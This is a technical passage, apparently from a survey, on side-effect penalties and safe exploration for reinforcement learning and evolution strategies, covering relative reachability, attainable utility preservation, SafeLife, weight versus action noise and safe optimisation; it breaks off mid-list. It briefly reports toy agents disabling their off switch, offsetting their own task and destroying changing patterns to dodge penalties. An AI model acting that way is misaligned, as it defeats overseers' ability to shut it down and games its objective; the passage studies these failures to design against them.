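d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Suppose the room has six grid cells, a door that the robot can open and close from either side, and a vase on a stand. The vase breaks permanently if the robot bumps the stand. Position, door and vase make 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. With γᵣ = 1, the robot can reach all 24 while the vase is intact, but only 12 once it has broken. The penalty is therefore 12/24 = 0.5 for breaking the vase and zero for opening the door. With a second vase there would be 48 states, and the penalty would be 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. If γᵣ is below 1, opening the door also has a small penalty,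 because it puts the states with a closed door one action farther away.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses auxiliary goals in place of states. These are reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ that may have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that the agent could earn on goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are

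PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

For example, the auxiliary goals might be putting flowers in the vase and closing the door, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing for now. Bumping the stand lowers the value of the vase goal to 0 and leaves the door goal at 10. PENALTY is then 10 and SCALE is 20, so the robot's reward falls by λ/2.

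The designer does not know the correct reward function, but Turner and colleagues argue that an action which ruins many arbitrary goals will probably ruin the correct one too. In one of their small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains so that it can penalise an agent for disabling its off switch. Such an agent can pursue its auxiliary goals better than if it had let people switch it off, which a measure of losses alone would not penalise. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, also favours absolute change because it discourages agents from manipulating or preserving particular capabilities. According to Krakovna and colleagues, however, penalising gains can also hinder useful changes.

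### Baselines and the behaviour they encourage

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the episode began | Interference: preventing changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing all episode | Offsetting: undoing the task's own benefits |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaving a harmful process to run once it has started |

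Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in 2018 with a tabular learner on small grids, using 20 random seeds. They scaled the results so that the best behaviour scored 1 and the unsafe behaviour scored 0. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. With a starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0, because the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. The other two baselines gave nearly optimal results.

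In the vase environment, the agent earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell. With an inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent lifted the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break. It did so because the penalty continued while the vase was intact, since the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoided this.

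Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grid worlds. AUP with a stepwise baseline and simulated look-ahead passed all five. Switching to an inaction baseline made it fail the vase task, switching to a starting-state baseline made it interfere with a passing pallet, and counting only losses made it disable the off switch. Relative reachability failed two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences. The results therefore support particular design choices more than they support either measure. Each grid world also contained only one side effect to avoid.

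The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens after the action and what happens after inaction, with the agent standing still from then on in both cases. Opening the door then incurs the penalty for the vase, but closing it afterwards does not remove that penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline.

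Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the problem unsolved. The agent should close the door but should not return the vase to the belt, and existing baselines encourage both kinds of offsetting or neither. Doing nothing may also be dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets harm be measured instead against a reference action that the designer specifies or a baseline policy supplies. The stepwise baseline remains in use, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

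### Scoring the penalty and learning its values

An evolution strategy can include either penalty in an episode's score. For AUP, the score is the return minus λ times the sum of PENALTY/SCALE over the steps. The difficulty is obtaining the values used to compute the penalties. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which means 576 values for the six-cell room, and AUP requires a Q-function for every auxiliary goal. The experiments above learned these values from individual steps, so an evolution strategy would still depend on step-by-step learning unless the values can be obtained another way.

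As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy by evolution under relative reachability or AUP, although Lehman proposed research of this kind in 2019. The case that these penalties would work with evolution therefore rests on their definitions. It also requires computing the penalty without a critic that learns alongside the policy, which can be done in at least three ways.

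### Fixed functions trained beforehand

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained the auxiliary values before the policy. Their agent first took 100,000 random steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A Q-network then learned the values for this reward over 1 million steps and stayed fixed while PPO trained the policy for another 3.9 million.

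An ES could replace PPO in the last stage without changing the penalty. At each step, the simulator would look up the network's values for the chosen action and for doing nothing. The preparation would still need step-based learning, which took 22% of all steps in this experiment. A fixed network can also be wrong in situations its training data did not cover, and selection would then favour candidates whose damage the network underestimates.

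Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, instead trained a separate agent solely to avoid side effects, and penalised the task policy when its action probabilities differed from the safety agent's. A safety agent trained on one task also worked on others without retraining, with results competitive with those from penalising side effects directly. Their gradient method needs a differentiable distance between the two sets of probabilities, whereas an ES could sum any distance over the episode.

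A hand-written table may be enough when there are few kinds of action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a registry that uses fixed rules to assign reversibility classes to AI agents' tool calls.

### Simulated branches

Branching from saved simulator states, already considered for nested risk measures, can also replace the Q-functions. At each step, one branch takes the robot's action and another does nothing. A controller then pursues an auxiliary goal from each branch, and its return estimates the corresponding Q-value. With one run per estimate, the count is

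100 steps × 10 auxiliary goals × 2 branches = 2,000 extra runs per episode.

A generation of 100 candidates needs 200,000 extra runs. If each run lasts 50 steps, every 100-step episode requires another 100,000 simulation steps. The method also needs a competent controller for each auxiliary goal, because random movement after the branch does not show what the robot could have achieved. A path planner may be enough for goals such as reaching a location.

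The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a way to reduce the number of simulation runs. Its method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete randomly drawn future tasks. It always simulates these tasks at the end of the episode, but at each earlier step it does so only with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a 100-step episode has about two such evaluations on average, so ten goals and two branches require about 40 runs instead of 2,000. Evaluating only the final state requires 20 runs.

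One of the two branches starts from the inaction baseline. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the baseline branch needs n′, the credit is γ^max(n, n′). The agent earns nothing extra for saving the sushi, because the baseline branch could not use it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this reward than doing nothing, which removes the incentive to interfere.

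### Comparing the final state with an inaction run

The substitute that needs the least computation is to run the simulator once with the robot standing still and compare the final state directly with the candidate's. This requires no auxiliary goals or value functions. In a deterministic simulator, one inaction run serves every candidate with the same starting state, so a generation of 100 candidates may need only one extra episode.

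In exchange, the designer has to decide which differences matter. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the total mass of waste. This penalty may lead the controller to choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

Because this method uses the inaction baseline, it also encourages offsetting. A robot can rescue the vase, collect the full reward and then put the vase back to break, all without penalty. One remedy is to base the task reward on the final state too, so that a robot that undoes the task loses the reward. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a related solution for step-based learners, which rewards every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real damage, and that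 some tasks have no clear point of completion.

### A vase, a door and some wind

In the six-cell room, the deviation is the number of objects (door and vase) that differ from the baseline. On windy days, the vase also breaks if the door stays open for five steps. The table gives the total penalty per episode, with rollouts long enough to include the wind's effect.

| What happens | Stepwise | Stepwise with rollouts | Final state |
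|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: the robot bumps the stand and the vase breaks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm: the robot opens the door and leaves it open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm: the robot opens the door and closes it 40 steps later | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Windy: the robot leaves the door open and the vase breaks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Windy: the robot closes the door after 3 steps | 2 | 4 | 0 |

On windy days, only the final-state penalty favours closing the door. The plain stepwise penalty does not count the broken vase. With rollouts, the stepwise penalty counts the vase when the door opens, but then adds 2 more for closing the door, because doing nothing at that point would have led to an open door and a broken vase. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for closing the door, but the robot would still have no reason to close it.

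The final-state penalty misses temporary damage. In the third row it is 0, even if the open door let in cold air for 40 steps. It is also 0 if the robot breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one from a cupboard, unless the comparison includes the cupboard. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 tasks for language-model agents that use tools, addresses a similar gap by checking whether every change during the task was authorised.

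An ES can detect temporary damage with little extra computation, because the inaction run already contains a state for every step. Adding up the deviations over the whole episode gives 40 for the door in the third row. Detecting damage that occurs after the episode requires a longer simulation. For example, if the robot opens the door two steps before the end on a windy day, the vase is still intact in the final state.

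### How SafeLife scores side effects

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns on marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns are worth no points and are easy to destroy. Yellow patterns come from random generators called spawners and grow back after a disturbance.

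To score side effects, SafeLife lets the grid evolve after the episode and samples 1,000 states. It does the same after an equally long run in which the agent takes no action. For each type of cell, it averages each set of states into a density map and computes the earth-mover distance between the two maps, which is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other. Moving a cell by k squares adds a penalty of tanh(k/5), or about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a cell adds a penalty of 1.

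Averaging is necessary because two random patterns rarely match at any one moment. Even when averaged over 1,000 states, two inaction runs differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. A robot simulator with random events would need the same averaging, so a single inaction run would no longer be enough.

The benchmark score, as given on Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page, is

75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects,

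where reward and side effects are fractions of their possible totals. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect one scores close to 100.

The benchmark's rules forbid training on the side-effect score, although an ES could do so directly because the score is one number per episode. The aim is to find methods that also avoid side effects nobody listed. A training penalty must treat all cell colours alike, and Wainwright and Eckersley also rule out full simulations of the environment during training. Results from an ES trained against an inaction run would therefore not be comparable with the published ones.

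### Results on SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent on 100 levels, ten times per level. They reported performance as a fraction of the available task reward and side effects as a fraction of the possible maximum.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
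|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Build, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Build, no spawners | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects but also reduced performance. With spawners, a penalty of 0.5 increased the damage to yellow patterns tenfold, because the agent could avoid future penalties by destroying whatever kept changing. The same kind of interference occurred on a smaller scale in the sushi grid. Partnership on AI, the organisation behind SafeLife, describes the penalty as easy to compute but not a good way to measure side effects.

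Turner and colleagues (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, mostly with four sets of eight levels and five random seeds per set. The table compares AUP with PPO trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP side effects, relative to PPO | AUP reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove, easy | About 75% | Similar |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

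A starting-state penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where nothing changes on its own, but agents using it usually earned no reward when spawners were present. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest when the surroundings change on their own.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. Turner and colleagues measured it on the same levels they used for training. In separate runs on the easy building task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Training on more levels also tended to increase side effects, although AUP still did better than PPO. These experiments support using a fixed auxiliary network with a step-based learner, but they do not show how well an ES would learn from the summed penalties.

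### Penalties that stop the robot from acting

A robot that stands still receives no impact penalty under either inaction baseline, so a large weight makes standing still the best policy. In the 2019 grid worlds, AUP agents never finished the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so PENALTY/SCALE was 1 and the goal was worth 1 − λ. In SafeLife, AUP agents stopped moving once λ rose far enough above 0.5. *RLVP* (2026) reports that in the extreme case, training on a penalty with no outcome reward, task success fell to zero for every random seed.

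Evolutionary search can have the same problem early on. Before any candidate can do the task, the ones that barely move have the lowest impact and may take over the population. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent learned the task first. An ES can follow the same schedule, or set a separate limit on impact and let a Lagrange multiplier adjust the weight. Tuning λ by hand is less reliable because, as Lindner and colleagues warn, the useful range can be very narrow. Lowering λ in fixed steps may then skip that range, so that the robot goes from doing nothing to causing damage.

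## Exploring by changing weights or by changing actions

Budgets, risk limits and impact penalties all judge what a policy has done. A learner also has to try behaviour it has not tried before, and on a physical robot those trials can do damage themselves. An evolution strategy produces new behaviour by adding noise to the weights, while most step-based methods add noise to the actions. If μ(s; θ) is the action that a network with weights θ chooses in state s, the two methods replace it with

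- μ(s; θ) + noise, with new noise at every step;
- μ(s; θ + σε), with ε drawn once and held for the whole episode.

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) points out that a robot with action noise almost never takes the same action twice in the same state, whereas a robot with weight noise repeats its action whenever it returns to that state during the episode.

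### Drift from a small steering error

Suppose a robot should drive straight across the room, and its steering command sets how many degrees it turns at each step. Independent action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees partly cancels out, so after 100 steps the heading is off by about 0.1 × √100 = 1 degree. If weight noise raises the bias weight of the steering output by 0.1, every command is off in the same direction, and the heading ends up off by 0.1 × 100 = 10 degrees. At 5 centimetres per step, the robot finishes about 5 centimetres to one side with action noise and 44 centimetres with weight noise. The ratio between the two heading errors is the square root of the number of steps, so it grows with episode length.

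Feedback reduces the gap. If the policy reads a compass and corrects a tenth of its heading error at each step, the error settles at 1 degree with the constant offset and about 0.23 degrees with the independent noise. However, weight noise can also change the weights that make the correction, while action noise leaves them intact.

### When a steady deviation is safer

Rapidly changing commands can damage a robot even if it never hits anything. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried action noise on a tendon-driven robot neck. They had to stop early because the noise was damaging the tendons and would have broken them.

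In simulation, jerkiness is the average squared change between consecutive actions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares action noise with weight noise during training with SAC, a step-based learner, with ten runs per entry.

| Task | Jerkiness, action noise | Jerkiness, weight noise | Return, action noise | Return, weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2,994 | 2,834 |
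| Ant | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3,394 | 3,294 |
| Hopper | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2,434 | 1,685 |
| Walker2d | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2,225 | 2,294 |

With weight noise, motion was almost as smooth as with no noise, but the return on Hopper fell by about 30%. Raffin and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise that adds a random function of the state to the action and redraws that function every few steps. Redrawing it every 8 steps made the motion less jerky than ordinary action noise did on all four tasks and gave a higher average return on three. In the steering example, redrawing the offset every 8 steps would cause a drift of about 2.8 degrees. The team used this method to train the neck, a walking robot and a model car directly on the hardware.

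For collisions, the answer depends on what the limit covers. Suppose the robot drives alongside a glass cabinet and touches it at any step where the command deviates toward the glass by more than three standard deviations. The chance of such a deviation is 0.135%. If deviations do not accumulate, 100 steps give:

| | Noise redrawn at every step | Noise held for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any contact | 13% | 0.135% |
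| Steps of contact in an episode that has contact | About 1 | 100 |
| Average steps of contact per episode | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | About 2 | 13.5 |

A limit on average contact favours neither weight noise nor action noise. A limit on the chance of any contact favours weight noise, and a CVaR limit favours action noise. But if deviations accumulate, as in the steering example, and the gap between obstacles is narrow, weight noise no longer has the lower chance of contact.

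### Collision counts during training

Few experiments have counted safety violations under both weight noise and action noise. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, trained a simulated vehicle to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles. They used TD3, a step-based learner with a critic, for 50 episodes with ten random seeds. Some versions also had a safety monitor that replaced dangerous commands.

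| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2% | 31.7% | 66.3% |
| TD3 with weight noise | 3.6% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| TD3 with monitor | 50.2% | 0.8% | 49% |
| TD3 with monitor and weight noise | 40.4% | 1.3% | 58.3% |

The monitor made far more difference than the choice of noise, but without it, weight noise still cut collisions by more than a third. Part of this reduction probably came from vehicles staying out of the way. Plain TD3 learned to wait at the bottom of the area, where no obstacle could reach it, and with weight noise even more episodes ended without a goal or a collision. Of the episodes that ended in a goal or a collision, collisions made up 94% under plain TD3 and 84% under weight noise. TD3 normally explores with action noise, but Chen and Liu do not specify the noise in their plain version, so the two versions may not have used equal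 amounts.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) tested only action noise, in a method that hands control to a recovery policy when the robot is in danger. On HalfCheetah, the average number of falls was 164 without added noise, 182 at a noise level of 0.05 and 388 at 0.10. The standard deviations across ten seeds were between 211 and 329, so only the increase at 0.10 is noticeable, and even that is uncertain. At 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's own actions, the average rose to 1,659.

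As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have counted violations during training for both an evolution strategy and an action-noise learner with noise of matched size. Learning was steadier with weight noise in the comparison of C-PGPE with C-PGAE, but that does not show that weight noise leads to fewer violations.

### How a weight change alters the actions

A small change δ in the weights changes one action output a by approximately

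a(s; θ + δ) − a(s; θ) ≈ Σⱼ (∂a/∂θⱼ) · δⱼ.

This is the first-order Taylor expansion. Each derivative is the action's sensitivity to one weight in state s. If every δⱼ is independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the change in the action is σ times the length of the gradient vector. With 10,000 weights, each with a sensitivity of 1, the length is 100, so noise with σ = 0.02 changes the action by about 2.

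Sensitivities can differ greatly between layers. For example, suppose a network with two weights in a row computes a steering command a = w₂ · w₁ · x. With w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 20 and x = 1, the command is 2. Its sensitivity to w₁ is w₂x = 20, and its sensitivity to w₂ is w₁x = 0.1. Adding 0.05 to w₁ raises the command from 2 to 3, while adding 0.05 to w₂ raises it only to 2.005.

In a deep network, the effect of a change in an early layer passes through every later layer. If each of 15 later layers multiplies that effect by 1.5, it grows about 440-fold before it reaches the output. If each multiplies it by 0.7, less than 1% remains. Weight noise with the same σ can therefore ruin behaviour when applied to one layer but barely affect it when applied to another.

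### Mutations scaled by output gradients

*Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used these sensitivities to control mutation in a genetic algorithm. Its methods record a parent network's states and outputs during its own episode, then estimate how much a mutation would change those outputs. They need no extra episodes or critic.

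The simpler method, rescaling, picks a random direction in weight space and adjusts the step length until the average squared change in the outputs reaches a target. It works even if the network is not differentiable. But in the two-weight example, the sensitive weight w₁ accounts for nearly all the allowed change in the outputs, so w₂ hardly varies.

The gradient method adjusts each weight separately. For weight j, it computes

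sⱼ = √( Σₖ (average over states of |∂yₖ/∂θⱼ|)² ),

where yₖ are the network's outputs, and divides the proposed mutation by sⱼ. To change the steering command by 0.05 through either weight, it would add 0.0025 to w₁ or 0.5 to w₂.

Computing this average exactly takes a separate backward pass through the network for each recorded state. A second version needs less computation because it sums the gradients before taking their size, but opposite effects then cancel. If a weight makes the robot turn left in one state and right in another, its summed sensitivity may be zero even though the weight affects the robot in both states. A third version estimates sensitivity from the curvature of the output change along the proposed mutation.

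Lehman and colleagues compared these versions with ordinary Gaussian mutation, mostly over 20 runs per method.

| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4-bit sequences | Recurrent, about 1,300 weights | The gradient versions tested were faster than ordinary mutation |
| Robot in a maze, distance sensors | 16 hidden layers, 1,266 weights | The curvature version was faster, the exact version alone solved every run, and the summed version did no better than ordinary mutation |
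| Same maze, larger networks | 32 to 101 layers, up to about a million weights | The summed version solved more runs than ordinary mutation or the curvature version |
| Two mazes seen as images | 20,573 and 25,805 weights | The summed and curvature versions both did better than ordinary mutation |

In the first maze, the score was the remaining distance to the goal at the end of the episode, so it did not directly penalise hitting a wall. "Safe" in these experiments means that a mutation does not disrupt the parent's behaviour, not that the behaviour avoids harm. If the parent already drives into the table, a safe mutation tends to preserve that. Even a small change in steering may cause contact if the parent clears the table by 1 centimetre.

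The gradient method also depends on which states were recorded. If the robot has never seen stairs, the weights connected to its stair sensor may have had no effect on its outputs. The method then allows very large mutations to those weights unless the code caps them, and the child may behave unpredictably at its first staircase. Some hybrids of evolution and gradient learning use visited unsafe states to guide mutation.

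An evolution strategy can also use a separate noise scale σⱼ for each weight. It must then divide each weight's part of the update by σⱼ instead of the common σ, or the update will no longer follow the slope of the average score.

### Weight noise measured in actions

Plappert and colleagues used one noise scale, σ, for all weights and adjusted it according to its effect on the actions. Layer normalisation put the activations in each layer on a common scale, so that one σ could suit every layer. For a step-based learner with continuous actions, they measured the root-mean-square difference between the actions of the original and perturbed networks over a batch of stored states. They multiplied σ by 1.01 if this difference was at or below a target and divided it by 1.01 otherwise. A target of 0.2 gives the same average deviation per step as action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Halving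 σ takes about 70 updates, so the rule reacts slowly if the network suddenly becomes more sensitive to weight noise.

An evolution strategy can apply this rule without a critic, using states recorded in the previous generation. However, the rule controls only an average, so a d of 0.2 over 100 states may mean a change of 0.2 in every state, or a change of 2 in one state and none in the other 99. That one state could be the narrow gap beside the table. Matching d also doesn't make the drift equal, because the weight noise still pushes in a consistent direction for the whole episode.

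The experiments measured how well agents learned, not how many accidents they had. On HalfCheetah, learners with action noise got stuck flipping the robot onto its back and wriggling forward, while learners with weight noise escaped this behaviour. In two tasks with rare rewards, only weight noise led to successful policies, but on a harder one every kind of noise failed. The value-learning method DQN with weight noise beat the published results of the evolution strategy from Salimans and colleagues on 15 of 21 Atari games, using 25 times less data. An agent can therefore keep the same noise for a whole episode and still learn from single steps. Adaptive weight noise remains in use, for example in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025).

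### Crossover that preserves behaviour

Crossover can change behaviour far more than mutation, even when both parents behave identically. Suppose each parent has two hidden neurons, one that detects obstacles on the left and makes the robot turn right, and one that detects obstacles on the right and makes it turn left. If the parents store these neurons in opposite order, averaging their weights gives two neurons that respond equally to both sides. The output weights, which are +1 and −1 in the parents, average to zero, so the child never turns.

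In *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, Uriot and Izzo (2020) address this by feeding both parents the same inputs and matching neurons whose activations correlate. They reorder the neurons so that matched ones occupy the same positions, then average the weights. On the image-recognition task CIFAR-10, they tested 200 pairs of parents with an accuracy of about 40%. Ordinary averaging produced children with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while averaging after alignment produced children with 25% accuracy. On the simpler digit-recognition task MNIST, averaging aligned parents lost very little accuracy.

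Alignment requires only recorded inputs, so it suits black-box search, but these experiments included no control tasks. A drop from 40% to 25% would also be a large disruption for a robot. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids averaging weights. It trains the child to imitate its parents' actions in states from their recorded experience, and uses a critic to select which actions to imitate. This merges behaviour more directly but requires step-level learning.

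Neither method checks whether the child is safe. A blend of two safe behaviours may be unsafe, as with the two networks that pass the table on different sides.

### Robust weights near a safety limit

An evolution strategy with fixed σ maximises the average score of its perturbed policies, so it favours regions where small weight changes do little harm. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a simulated humanoid, using ten networks each from an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. Each network had about 167,000 weights and scored about 6,000 before perturbation. Lehman and colleagues made 1,000 perturbed copies of each network by adding noise with σ = 0.02 to its weights, then divided the copies' median score by the original score. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of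 their performance than those from the other two methods.

The test used the same weight noise as the evolution strategy's training. The genetic algorithm had trained with noise about a ninth as large, and TRPO with no weight noise. The result therefore confirms that the strategy achieves what it optimises. Lehman and colleagues left open whether such networks also withstand other disturbances, such as noise in the environment.

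Later theory gives some reason to expect this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon. If the return falls by at most L when the weights move by up to a distance E, it also falls by at most L when the actions change by up to some amount. To first order, that amount is at most E times the norm of the action sensitivities. The result assumes smooth rewards and a Gaussian policy with fixed spread. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites the same work as showing greater robustness to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards.

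All these results concern the return. If hitting furniture doesn't affect the return, a policy can maintain its return under every perturbation and still hit furniture each time.

Including collisions in the constraint can create a safety margin. The earlier robot, for example, has one weight and hits the table whenever that weight is above 0. Suppose its return rises with the weight and the budget allows a collision in 5% of episodes. With σ = 0.1, the search stops near θ = −0.16, where 5% of the perturbed policies collide but the policy at the centre does not. The margin is about 1.6σ, so it shrinks to 0.016 if σ falls to 0.01.

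The margin disappears when the unsafe region is small and lies between safe ones. Suppose a robot hits a thin table leg if its policy's weight is within 0.01 of zero, and otherwise passes to one side. If driving almost straight gives the highest return, the search may centre on zero. With σ = 0.1, 8% of the perturbed policies collide, which would satisfy a budget of 10%, but the centre policy collides every time.

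Lehman and colleagues showed the same failure in a two-dimensional test called the Donut, where the score rises toward a central peak but drops to zero in a small hole around it. With large noise (σ = 0.16), the evolution strategy placed the centre of its search distribution in the hole. With σ = 0.04, it kept the centre outside the hole, and with σ = 0.002 the centre settled at the edge, with almost no margin.

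In another of their tests, the Narrowing Path, the evolution strategy behaved more cautiously. The score increased along a steadily narrowing path, and with σ = 0.12 the strategy stopped before the narrow part because too many perturbed policies would have fallen off. A robot that avoids a tight gap for this reason gives up some return for safety, provided that failure lowers the score.

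## Limiting the number of unsafe trials during the search

Most of the methods so far limit only what the final policy does or where the search converges. The search may still run a candidate policy that drives into a glass cabinet. On a physical robot, such a collision can end the experiment, so the search also has to limit how many unsafe candidates it tries.

### The safe optimisation problem

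Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, define the safe optimisation problem as maximising f(x) while avoiding, as far as possible, any trial of an x that breaks the rule

s(x) ≥ h.

For the robot, x is a weight vector, f is the return, s is a measure of safety such as the smallest distance to any furniture, and h is the safety threshold. The search usually starts from safe seeds, which are policies already known to be safe. The safety budget is the number of unsafe trials the search may make, and the run ends when the search exceeds it. This differs from the cost budget d, which limits contact within an episode.

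The number of unsafe trials to allow depends on the application. Experiments on electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries allowed none, because a bad setting could harm the rats' rehabilitation. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a laboratory with several identical robots could allow one unsafe trial for each robot it can lose.

### Unsafe policies and unsafe episodes

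If a policy's results vary between episodes, "unsafe" can refer to the policy or to a single episode. Candidate B from the ranking example is safe by its average cost, but 40% of its episodes exceed the budget, so ten episodes will almost certainly include a violation.

If one unsafe episode can break the robot, the safety budget should limit the number of unsafe episodes. A budget of zero is very hard to meet. A search with 100 generations of 100 candidates runs at least 10,000 episodes, so for a 95% chance that none is unsafe, the average risk per episode must be at most about 1 in 200,000. Repeating episodes to measure a candidate more accurately adds chances of damage.

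### Violation avoidance

Kaji, Ikeda and Kita proposed violation avoidance in 2009 as an addition to any evolutionary algorithm. Before testing a new candidate, the algorithm finds the most similar candidate it has already tested. If that one was unsafe, the algorithm discards the new candidate and generates another.

The earlier robot with one weight hits the table whenever that weight is above 0. If the only tested policy has a weight of −0.3, which is safe, every new candidate has a safe nearest neighbour, so violation avoidance would accept even a weight of 0.1. After the robot hits the table at 0.1, the method rejects weights above −0.1, the midpoint between the two tested policies. Violation avoidance therefore cannot prevent the first accident if it starts only from safe seeds, which makes it unsuitable for a safety budget of zero.

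Multiplying distances to safe policies by 2 makes the method more cautious. In this example, it then rejects weights above −0.17, but also those below −0.7, which are safe. In 20-dimensional tests by Uchida and colleagues, this setting stopped the search by leaving it unable to generate acceptable candidates.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries to establish that a candidate is safe before testing it. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at untried points and gives a confidence interval for each prediction. It also uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast safety can change as the weights change. Each round has four steps:

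1. Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far.
2. Add a candidate x′ to the safe set if l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set, where l(x) is the lower end of the confidence interval at x.
3. Within the safe set, find the candidates that might be the best and those whose results might allow the set to grow.
4. Of these, test the candidate with the widest confidence interval.

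Suppose the robot must stay at least 5 centimetres from the table. At a weight of −0.3, the lower bound on its distance is 15 centimetres, and L is 100 centimetres per unit of weight. The 10-centimetre margin allows the weight to change by 0.1, so SafeOpt may test weights from −0.4 to −0.2.

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on its assumptions about the safety function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that the confidence intervals require an upper bound on a norm of that function, roughly a limit on how irregular it is. It concludes that algorithms relying on such a bound cannot at present ensure safety in practice, and presents an alternative that uses a Lipschitz bound to determine the safe set instead. Modified SafeOpt, another version, does not use the Lipschitz constant and tests any candidate whose own lower bound meets the threshold.

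### An evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, compared six algorithms:

- an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety;
- the same algorithm with violation avoidance;
- SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which tests the safe candidate with the highest upper confidence bound;
- modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB that do not need a Lipschitz constant.

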